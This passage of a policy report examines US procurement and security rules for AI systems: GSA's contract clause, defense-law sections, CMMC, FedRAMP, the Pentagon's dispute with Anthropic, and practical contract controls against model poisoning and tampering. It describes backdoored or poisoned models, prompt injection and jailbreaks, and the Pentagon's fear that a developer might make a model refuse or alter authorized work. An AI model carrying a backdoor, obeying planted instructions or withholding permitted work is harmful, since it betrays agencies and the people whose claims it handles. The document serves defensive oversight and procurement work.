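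Nvidia could answer that an unenforceable duty would not have protected the agency either. That seems right for a model that is free to download. It is less convincing for a developer that sells access to its model, because that developer signs contracts and could agree to keep records of its training data. The October clause applies to such a developer, but apparently only to protect Government Data.

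The prime contractor must still use "best efforts" to vet and oversee its AI subcontractors, and show compliance through flowdowns, documented checks and subcontractors' attestations (signed statements that they meet the requirements). Under the new definition, however, a developer that handles no Government Data is not a subcontractor, so the prime contractor may not even have to vet it. The benefits agency should therefore explicitly require the integrator to name any open-weight model it uses and explain where it got the files and how it checked them.

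### Foreign models

The March draft prohibited "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities." GSA took the idea of "American AI" from M-25-22, which only encourages agencies to buy AI developed and produced in the United States. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* noted that the ban extended to foreign-origin open-source components, so a contractor could have violated it by using even a small component written in Canada.

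CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models and Booz Allen's tests of Alibaba's suggest that the ban was based on a real security concern. Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that GSA asked the public over the summer about covert changes to foreign-owned models. But a model's nationality is a poor guide to its quality. CAISI's later results varied among Chinese models. The ban would have treated French and Chinese models alike, and it would not have protected agencies against a poisoned American model.

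In June, GSA replaced the ban with risk-based screening of foreign ownership, a change PSC welcomed. BSA wanted GSA to drop foreign restrictions on open-source components entirely, while the Association for Competitive Technology proposed a risk standard modeled on NIST's.

The October clause defines a "fully open model" as one whose architecture, weights, code and datasets are all public. Prime contractors do not have to pass requirements about foreign origin or control down to suppliers of these models or of other open-source components. This exception does not cover open-weight models, which include most of the leading Chinese models that an integrator might download.

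The distinction makes some sense for poisoning. If the training data is public, outsiders can search it for planted documents and, with enough computing power, retrain the model to check the result. Few people will do either for a dataset of trillions of tokens, and even full access to the weights and data would not reveal some of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed. The exception also gives developers a mild incentive to publish their data, though probably not enough to change what the largest companies do.

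### Reactions and the formal rule

Most published reactions since October have been favorable but wary. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) reports that Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the clause a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data. The title quotes Tillipman, who welcomed the removal of most of the language on unbiased AI principles. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity and acknowledge uncertainty.

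The clause keeps part of the older language, so agencies can still request documents and testing methods connected with the unbiased AI principles. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objected that nobody knows what "unsolicited ideological content" means. The vagueness could also weaken the clause as a security measure, because vendors who come to see government testing as political may resist it even when an agency only wants to check for leaks.

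Industry's response was less favorable. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, saw many improvements but also several areas that could discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir, which had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, did not respond to Will's request for comment. The argument so far has been about the clause's wording. The clause has been in force for less than two months, and nobody has published evidence of how contractors comply with it.

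GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts on November 6, Wiley reported. Formal rulemaking is supposed to follow, with another round of public comment, but GSA has announced no dates. The deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a regulation.

The clause is also still specific to GSA. In late October, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported calls for government-wide rules on AI in procurement, though the gap it identified concerns agencies' own use of AI to evaluate bids. Without a FAR clause on AI security, two agencies could hire the same integrator to build the same assistant and get quite different protection, depending on which contract each used.

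## What defense law and contract rules require

The Pentagon has its own contract rules, the DFARS, and GSA's clause reaches its purchases only when it orders through a GSA contract that includes the clause. Congress ordered separate AI security rules for defense in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization law, enacted on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 calls for a policy governing the Pentagon itself, and section 1513 calls for requirements on its contractors. Both leave the details to the Secretary of Defense, so neither supplies wording that a contracting officer could put into a contract. (Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, a name that many officials and court papers now use.)

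### Section 1512's policy for the department

Section 1512 of the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) required the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. The policy has to address seven kinds of attack. The full text is in the law database AGORA (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025).

| Attack named in section 1512 | Meaning |
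|---|---|
| Model serialization attacks | Model files that run an attacker's program when someone loads them |
| Model tampering | Unauthorized changes to a model, such as edited weights |
| Data leakage | Disclosure of data that a model has learned or can read |
| Adversarial prompt injection | Text that a model reads as material but obeys as an instruction |
| Model extraction | Copying a model by collecting its answers |
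| Model jailbreaks | Prompts that defeat a model's safety training |
| Supply chain attacks | Corruption of parts that come from other companies |

Data poisoning isn't on the list, although "supply chain attacks" probably includes it. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring to protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation," which would cover a poisoned model. It must require security measures throughout a system's life and staff training on how to recognize weaknesses specific to AI.

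Section 1512 also required the Secretary to review the department's practices and report to the two armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must cover AI software that staff use without authorization and models from foreign countries of concern. It must also identify security gaps and any new legal powers the Pentagon needs, but none of these requirements binds contractors directly.

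### Section 1513's requirements for contractors

Section 1513 requires a security framework that covers poisoning, tampering and exposure. The Secretary must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action," to make contractors follow it. The second option might allow a class deviation like GSA's, which would be faster than formal rulemaking.

If a military health program bought its own version of the claims assistant, the framework could set rules for the developer's training data, which the GSA clause apparently does not cover. Congress defined the covered technology as the system the Pentagon acquires and all the components involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, weights, training methods, the data used in development, and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy.

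The definition of who must comply is narrower. A "covered entity" has a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology. The phrase "other agreement" matters because the Pentagon's four 2025 deals with leading AI companies are generally not subject to the FAR. The health program's integrator would clearly be covered, but on a plain reading, a developer whose only contract is with the integrator would not be, even though its weights and training data are covered technology. The Pentagon could try to bind that developer through a flowdown clause, but it would probably meet the same objections that led GSA to narrow its own.

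Section 1513 calls for multiple levels of security but doesn't specify how many. Protection must be proportional to the risk that theft or tampering would pose to national security or foreign policy. The framework must give priority to the most capable AI systems, which attackers are most likely to want. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work, military command, weapons and classified information. The category generally excludes routine administrative systems such as payroll.

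A model's capability is a reasonable guide to whether a foreign government would steal its weights, but it poorly predicts the harm that tampering could do. A thief would gain little from a small classifier that distinguishes tanks from trucks, yet a backdoor in it could get people killed. The Pentagon can still put such a classifier in a high tier because the proportionality rule covers tampering as well as theft.

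Congress also limited how burdensome the requirements can be. As far as practicable, the Pentagon must tailor them narrowly to the technology and to each company's task, so a company that only stores weights should not face rules written for one that trains models. The Secretary must weigh the security benefit against any slowdown in AI development and deployment. Checking the signature on a downloaded model takes minutes and would easily pass that test. Searching trillions of training tokens for poisoned data might delay a model's release and still miss most of the poison. A contractor could cite the statute to oppose a burdensome control backed by weak evidence, though the Secretary makes the final judgment.

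### What the Pentagon has delivered

The policy under section 1512 and a status update under section 1513 were due on June 16, 2026. The contractor framework itself has no deadline, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered any of the three documents on time. The Washington Examiner's *Binders won't stop bullets*, a commentary on section 1513, noted that the June deadline had passed but did not say whether Congress had received the update. In early August, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the section 1512 report as still due. Neither section requires publication, so the Pentagon may have sent the documents to Congress privately. That would satisfy the law but leave the health program's integrator unable to prepare for requirements it hasn't seen.

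The Pentagon's last large cybersecurity program for contractors began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defense law and became final only in autumn 2025, according to Crowell & Moring. At the same pace, the AI framework would reach contracts in late 2031.

Other parts of the 2026 law could produce security requirements and guidance sooner. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a Pentagon team that must develop a common way of assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements. The National Security Agency must also write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign governments.

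### CMMC and its suspension

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks whether contractors protect government information on their own computers. Its middle level is for companies that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified, and they must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST standard SP 800-171. In CMMC's first phase, which began in November 2025, most contractors assessed themselves. In the second phase, planned for November 10, 2026, many would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor.

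On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its CMMC cybersecurity certification program and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Contractors must still meet the NIST standard. The Pentagon is checking compliance through self-assessments and a limited number of government-led assessments (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

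By September 9 the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than half favored the pause and that the program had hit small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard." Outside assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow the rules. They have a financial interest in the answer, but the question is fair because self-assessments rely on companies to report accurately on themselves.

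Section 1513 remains in force despite the suspension. Congress told the Pentagon to build the AI framework on existing ones, including CMMC, "to the maximum extent feasible," which allows for alternatives. But officials now have to extend CMMC while redesigning it, and they have lost, at least for now, the outside assessors who might also have checked AI requirements.

CMMC was also an awkward base for AI security because SP 800-171 mainly protects the confidentiality of information. The health program's integrator could meet all 110 requirements and still install a model that already had a backdoor. The standard would help protect patients' records and a model fine-tuned on them, but it would not normally apply to a commercial developer's own weights, which are not government information.

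Davies's criticism of "point-in-time assessments" applies strongly to AI, because a CMMC certificate was meant to last three years and a developer might replace a hosted model many times in that period. Contractors also complained that the Pentagon marks controlled information inconsistently. An integrator that can't tell which letters are controlled may not know how carefully it must protect a training set made from them.

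### Bills that could change the rules

Congress has not finished the fiscal 2027 defense bill. On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text that draws on the version it approved in June and the one the House passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions that day and had not settled all their differences. Sections 1512 and 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense law remain in force unless Congress enacts a change.

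Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would start a pilot program on automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. Such tools typically locate sensitive data and show who can open it. They could reveal that too many people have access to the patients' letters, but would do little about poisoned text in a developer's web data. Section numbers restart each year, so the same number can refer to different provisions. For example, a House Armed Services Committee draft for 2027 used 1512 and 1513 for provisions on deploying AI models rapidly and on autonomous systems.

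A separate Senate bill would address theft and sabotage more directly. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed reporting duties for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026). A company would have to disclose who can access its model weights and confirm every 90 days that its information is still accurate. It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability in a model.

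These duties would fill a gap in the GSA clause, whose 72-hour notice requirement applies only when the clause itself has been violated. Under the Senate bill, the theft alone would trigger the duty to report. But a company can report only what it discovers, and the $100 million threshold would exclude many integrators.

### Bans on DeepSeek and other foreign models

Section 1532 of the 2026 law also prohibits the Pentagon from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek or its parent company, High Flyer. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the ban also covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which would include Alibaba's Qwen models. The law firm Freshfields notes that the restrictions also apply to contractors while they perform defense or intelligence contracts. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems.

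The Secretary can waive the Pentagon's ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for work such as counterterrorism. The waiver for evaluation lets the Pentagon study the banned models for backdoors without relying on them.

A ban is much easier to write than a test, and it doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular model is compromised. CAISI found that DeepSeek agents followed planted instructions far more often than American ones, which gives the ban some support. But renamed derivatives are hard to trace, so the health program's integrator can be confident that it complies only if it has a record of which models its own model came from.

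### Supply-chain-risk designations

Two older laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that Congress hasn't named. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a defense system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it or otherwise subvert it. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers data extraction and uses "manipulate" instead of "subvert."

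A developer that deliberately planted a backdoor would fit either definition. Both laws deal with risk, so the Pentagon can act before an attack occurs or a backdoor is found. This helps because tests for backdoors are poor, but it also makes the limits of "risk" very important. In 2026 two courts reached opposite conclusions about those limits in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

### The Anthropic dispute

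Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship broke down. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

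On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under both laws.

The Pentagon argued that the restrictions gave Anthropic an "operational veto" over the military. At first it also warned that the company might shut off or alter Claude during an operation, but it later focused on the possibility that Anthropic would deliver a poisoned update. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, defended the Pentagon's position. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he wrote that military operations become uncertain when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

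Anthropic replied that the laws were meant for hostile states and other bad actors, and that it had openly negotiated a contract term. Its restrictions existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon installed Claude on a national security system, Anthropic could not access the model or see how the military used it.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the section 3252 designation of Anthropic was unlawful. Lin read that law as aimed at covert acts, and found no reasonable basis to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its model. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required safeguards. For example, the law requires it to consider less intrusive measures, but the record contained only boilerplate statements that none were available. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael,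 the official negotiating with Anthropic, although the Pentagon's rules assign that assessment to its intelligence under secretary. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk under section 4713. The majority gave the Pentagon more deference on national security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it would not do work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

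The majority read "manipulate" as meaning to skillfully arrange, operate or control something, with no need for a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority as looking at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant intentional subversion by deception. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, says the decision leaves other contractors unsure what terms they can safely ask for.

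| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27, 2026: designation unlawful | September 25, 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| View of the definition | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation, whatever the motive |

A practical argument supports the majority's approach. If a model refuses to work during an operation, the military has the same problem whether the developer was hostile or principled. And because no test can rule out a backdoor in an update, the Pentagon has to place some trust in the developer. But it has to place that trust in every developer, so this does not explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than its competitors. The Pentagon could also have stopped buying Claude under its ordinary procurement powers, as Lin noted. Under the broader reading, it can also keep a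 company out of other contractors' defense work because of an open disagreement over terms, without any evidence of tampering.

A designation can also miss part of the technical risk. The Justice Department told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. If a model had been sabotaged, the code it wrote could compromise that system. The Pentagon would need a separate instruction to prevent this.

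Lin's ruling set aside the section 3252 designation and found that several civilian agencies, including GSA, acted unlawfully when they cut off Anthropic. The section 4713 designation still allows the Pentagon to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

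## How contract requirements are checked and enforced

Few suppliers will be excluded the way the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. Under an ordinary contract, the agency first has to find out whether the contractor is complying. For example, the claims assistant's contract might require the integrator to check the signature on every model file before loading it. The agency could accept the integrator's word, rely on an outside assessor, try to load an altered file itself, or have software alert it whenever a check fails.

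### Four ways to check

An attestation is the cheapest and least independent check. It covers only what the contractor knows. The integrator's managers can honestly attest that their company checks signatures without knowing that an engineer in a hurry skips the step.

An outside assessor might discover this by interviewing the engineer and reading the server's logs. But the contractor usually chooses and pays the assessor, who may lose business by being strict. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors they select. This is true of most products an agency might buy, but there are exceptions, since CAISI has published its own tests of Chinese models.

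| Method | Cost | Independence | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Low | None | Practices the contractor knows about |
| Third-party assessment | High, mostly for the contractor | Partial, because the contractor usually pays | Records, settings and staff practices at the time of the visit |
| Government testing | High in skilled staff time | Strong | How the system behaves, and its files if the contract gives access |
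| Continuous monitoring | High to set up, lower afterwards | Depends on who runs the monitoring software | Changes in whatever the software measures |

Continuous monitoring suits hosted models best because they can change between an assessor's visits. But the contractor often runs the monitoring software, and a missing patch is much easier to detect than false information that was planted deliberately. An assessor could ask a developer where its training data came from, but is unlikely to ask unless the assessment standard requires it.

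### What a FedRAMP authorization examines

Before a federal system goes live, an agency official must formally accept its security risks, a decision called an authority to operate. FedRAMP lets agencies share much of this work for cloud services. In its traditional process, the cloud provider documents how it meets a set of security controls from NIST's catalog, SP 800-53. A service of moderate sensitivity must meet 323 of them. An accredited assessor hired by the provider tests the controls. The provider then submits regular vulnerability scans and undergoes a yearly reassessment. GAO reported in 2024 that agencies and providers said their costs ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars.

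These controls deal with matters such as passwords, encryption, patching and logs. They are a good match for ordinary exposure risks.

In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a faster process called 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence. It also drops the rule that a provider must have an agency sponsor, according to GSA's *AI in action* (2025). A second pilot phase, which FedRAMP (2025) planned to run through March 2026, added requirements meant to make authorizations easier for other agencies to reuse and keep current.

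AI services got a priority route in August 2025. To qualify, a chatbot-style service must meet five criteria published by FedRAMP (2025):

- It has business features such as single sign-on and role-based access.
- It guarantees that customers' data stays separate and protected.
- At least five large agencies want it, or the council of federal chief information officers recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's schedules.
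- It can meet the 20x requirements within two months.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and the company's API had 20x authorization at the moderate level by April 27, 2026.

Under the data separation criterion, anything a model learns from a customer's data also must not leave that customer's environment without permission, which addresses exposure. None of the five criteria covers where the developer got its training data or whether anyone looked for a backdoor.

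The underlying controls cover part of the problem. An assessor could apply the SP 800-53 controls on software integrity and suppliers to a file of weights. Like a signature, this check could show only that nobody had changed the weights since the provider approved them. Web pages that a developer collected for training years earlier probably fall outside the cloud service that the assessor examines.

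A FedRAMP authorization also covers only the provider's service. If the integrator loads an open-weight model onto an authorized cloud, FedRAMP has not assessed that model, the policy index or the assistant's permissions. The agency has to examine all three for its own authority to operate.

Officials are under pressure to authorize systems faster. Courtney reports that military authorizations routinely take three to six months or longer, while a January 2026 memorandum from Defense Secretary Hegseth calls for deploying the latest models within 30 days of release. The memorandum created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Courtney would prefer a standing certification that one military service could accept from another. That seems safer than case-by-case waivers, which save time partly by skipping checks.

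### NIST's unfinished AI controls

NIST is developing two documents that could give assessors specific things to check. The first is a set of control overlays, which adapt SP 800-53 to particular kinds of AI system. FedRAMP and agency authorizations already use SP 800-53, so an overlay could become part of their checks fairly easily.

NIST plans overlays for five situations: using a generative assistant, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running one agent, running several agents, and developing AI. They are meant to cover components such as training data, weights and configuration settings. The overlay for developers could matter most for poisoning, because it would apply when developers choose the training data.

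NIST has made slow progress on these overlays. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no public draft of any overlay. The outline covers predictive AI, so it wouldn't fit the claims assistant. In October 2026, NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in the project's title after an executive order told agencies to use the new term.

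The second document, the Cyber AI Profile, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It describes outcomes an organization should achieve but lets the organization choose the controls, so it is more useful for planning than for deciding whether a contractor has complied. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). It held three working sessions in April and May and was still reviewing comments in November, according to its page for the renamed *Cyber SI Profile*.

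An agency can copy ideas from either document into a contract now. But if a clause required compliance with "NIST's AI overlays," an assessor would have no finished version to test against.

### The end of mandatory software attestation

For ordinary software, agencies had a common attestation form until January 2026. Producers had to attest, among other things, that they built their software in secure environments and kept provenance records for its components. OMB introduced the requirement after the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders altered the company's build process so that its official, signed updates carried a backdoor to customers, including federal agencies.

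OMB director Russell Vought ended the mandate on January 23, 2026, in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Agencies may still use the form and write contracts that require a software bill of materials (a list of a product's components) on request. They must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and develop security policies that match their own risks.

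Vought argued that the old policy imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes," diverted agencies from writing requirements suited to their needs, and neglected insecure hardware. The first point has some merit, because signing a form doesn't make a build server safer, and paperwork can take money that a company might have spent on security. The law firm Wiley adds in *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) that the duty had created uncertainty for contractors.

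The argument for keeping the mandate is that a common form set a minimum standard. A small agency with no software security specialist could demand the same assurances as a large one. Now it must decide for itself what to ask for, and a supplier to ten agencies may receive ten different questionnaires. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the change as a shift to a decentralized approach whose practical effect is not yet known.

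For the claims assistant, the bill of materials is probably the more useful of the two optional tools. After the LiteLLM attack, an agency with current bills of materials could have seen within minutes which of its contractors used the package. Vought sensibly advises that, for a cloud service, the bill of materials should cover the software running in production. Neither tool would have revealed much about poisoned training data, because both were made for software.

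### Who tests models for agencies

GSA runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several companies and compare them using GSA's evaluation tools. *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using it in June 2026 and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. The platform was free until September. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), GSA's Ryan Palmer says the agency handles "most of the boring work," meaning acquisition and testing.

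In March 2026, GSA signed an agreement with CAISI to improve this testing. According to GSA, CAISI will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal workflows, and the two will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the work will cover security as well as performance, before and after deployment. Sharing test results makes sense because 40 agencies don't each need to test the same model for prompt injection. But a result from USAi applies to the model as GSA runs it, so the benefits agency still has to test the assistant with its own index and permissions.

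CAISI (now CAISSI) is small for the work it has taken on. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent director. The director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

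Critics fear that officials will soften CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think a closer link to the White House could bring the center more money and influence. The halt in publication harms buyers more immediately, because CAISI's reports were among the few independent results that a contracting officer could compare with a vendor's own.

It also has other priorities. The first benchmark from its partnership with the company Scale AI appeared in October 2026, 20 months after the partnership began, and doesn't test for poisoning or tampering. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, FedScoop reports in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot be trained on them. NIST's separate AI Technology Evaluation also grades models on data that only NIST holds,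 according to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Agencies could take the same precaution when they test for poisoning and tampering.

That leaves a lot to agency staff, and auditors have found weaknesses in their oversight for years. In 2023 the Defense Department's inspector general reviewed five audits since 2018 and reported that contracting officials had consistently failed to set up ways to verify that contractors protected sensitive information. The same year, GAO found that the department lacked department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. Courtney argues that the practical gaps remain.

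### Ordinary contract remedies

An agency that finds a violation will usually ask the contractor to fix it. Under the GSA clause, the agency can also suspend use of the model while it investigates. If the problem is serious and the contractor doesn't correct it, the agency can terminate the contract for cause and seek damages. It can also end the contract for its own convenience without proving fault, but it must pay for work already done and some of the contractor's costs. In extreme cases, an agency can bar a company from new federal contracts, usually for up to three years.

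Damages are harder to recover once the government has accepted the work. Suppose a poisoned assistant affects 8,000 claims and reopening each one costs $150, for a total of $1.2 million. Under the FAR's standard terms for commercial products and services, the contractor is not liable for consequential damages from defects in accepted work unless an express warranty provides otherwise. These are losses that follow indirectly from the defect, and the integrator would argue that they include the cost of reopening claims. An agency that wants to recover such costs should negotiate a warranty that covers them before it signs the contract.

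### The False Claims Act

The government has a stronger remedy when a contractor misrepresents its security. The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal payment or causes someone else to submit one. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The falsehood must also be material, meaning roughly that it could affect the decision to pay. A company found liable owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. If an agency paid $500,000 more than an insecure system was worth, the company would owe $1.5 million before penalties.

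A 2025 settlement with MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, shows how such a case works. The company's contracts required it to meet the 110 requirements in NIST's SP 800-171 and to report a score, which can range from −203 to 110. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told the company that its true score was −142. It did not correct the record until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. The whistleblower who brought the case received $851,000 of that, or 18.5%.

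The government had a specific written statement, a consultant's report that contradicted it, and an 11-month delay. It did not have to show that anyone had stolen data. The whistleblower also mattered, because an employee may know that a documented control is not in place when no outside tester could tell.

Vague requirements weaken such cases because a company that misread an unclear rule can argue that it didn't knowingly break it. According to Kyzer's commentary *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (2026), contractors are still unsure what information they must protect and who is responsible for identifying it. M-26-05 may also weaken cases, since an agency that stops collecting attestations has fewer written statements to hold a supplier to.

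### Why poisoning strains these remedies

MORSECORP knew its true score because a consultant had measured it. A developer that has never checked its training data for poison has no comparable report. The False Claims Act could still apply if the developer falsely attested that it had screened its data, but someone must first have asked for that attestation. The Act could apply even if the developer's only contract was with the integrator, because it covers those who cause others to submit false claims.

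The cause of a failure is also difficult to prove. If the assistant keeps approving claims from one clinic, an attacker may have altered the agency's letters, or the genuine letters may have favored that clinic. The model's developer and the integrator that fine-tuned it can also blame each other. The agency has no good way to determine the cause unless it has the original model, the fine-tuned weights and an independent copy of the letters.

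Enforcement gets harder as time passes. Suppose an insider alters 90 letters in 2027, the contract ends in 2029, and the clinic begins submitting false claims only in 2031, after a new supplier has reused the same letters. By then the first integrator will normally have deleted its model weights, as the GSA clause requires. Under the standard commercial terms, the government can act on a hidden defect only within a reasonable time after it discovered the defect or should have discovered it. The integrator would argue that the agency should have discovered it in 2027 by comparing the letters with its own records. The government could still sue over a false attestation, because the False Claims Act allows at least six years from the violation and sometimes ten, but it would have to prove what the integrator knew four years earlier about a model that has since been deleted.

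## Which controls a contract can realistically require

An integrator that has deleted its model weights can do little for an agency that discovers a fraud years later. The most useful contract terms are therefore ones that the agency can check while the claims assistant is running and the contractor is still waiting for payment. Four tests help to decide whether a control belongs in the contract:

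1. The contractor can perform it.
2. The agency can observe whether the contractor did.
3. The duty reaches the company that controls the risk.
4. The agency has a usable remedy for a breach, such as rejecting a delivery, restoring an earlier version or recovering money.

A rule that two people must approve every change to the policy index passes all four tests. Ordinary software can enforce it, an agency employee can test it by trying to make a change alone, the integrator runs the index, and the agency can withhold payment until the rule works. A duty to "follow industry best practice" does badly, mainly because the parties can argue indefinitely about whether the contractor met it. Most controls fall somewhere in between, and adding a second control can sometimes make up for one control's weakness.

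### The letters, the policy index and permissions

The strongest controls apply to the parts of the claims assistant that the integrator builds itself. The contract can require provenance records showing where each fine-tuning letter came from and who changed it. NSA, CISA and partner agencies recommend checking the data store's digital certificate at every training run, and aborting the run and auditing the data if the check fails. The buying agency can test this check by adding an altered letter to a trial dataset and seeing whether training stops. If someone discovers a bad letter later, the integrator can fine-tune the original model again without it.

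Controls on changes to the policy index are just as practical. Code repositories have offered two-person approval and full version histories for years, so the integrator doesn't have to invent them. The main burden is the reviewers' time. If the agency changes 60 documents a month and a second reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the reviews take ten hours a month. The contract should require the same controls for any reference database that the integrator supplies, since the GSA clause may not protect it.

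Limits on the assistant's permissions also pass all four tests if ordinary software outside the model enforces them. A tester can sign in as a caseworker assigned to 40 claims, ask the assistant about a claim that isn't one of them, and check whether it returns anything from that file. If it does, the agency can disconnect the assistant from the case system until the integrator fixes the fault.

### Model files and fixed versions

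An integrator that runs its own copy of a model can check the model's signature every time the server loads it. The signing software is free, and Nvidia began signing the models in its catalog in 2025. The agency can test the check by altering a copy of the model file and confirming that the server refuses to load it. If an open-weight developer doesn't sign its releases, the integrator can record and sign the hash of the copy it downloaded. This lets the integrator detect later changes to the model but can't prove that the download was genuine.

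With a hosted model, the integrator has no file to check, so the nearest substitute is a fixed version with notice of changes. Developers already sell dated versions, and the GSA clause provides a period for the agency to compare the old model with the new one. Zava recommends settling when that period starts and how the customer will access the new model while the old one is still available. He would also ask to see the developer's own retirement notice alongside the integrator's migration plan.

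Vendors can also shut down the tools an agency uses for testing. OpenAI scheduled its Evals service, which customers use to test models, to shut down on November 30, 2026. Anthropic was due to retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same day. An agency that depended on both would have had to rebuild its tests while judging a replacement model. The agency should keep its 200 sample claims and scoring rules in its own files, where any testing tool can use them.

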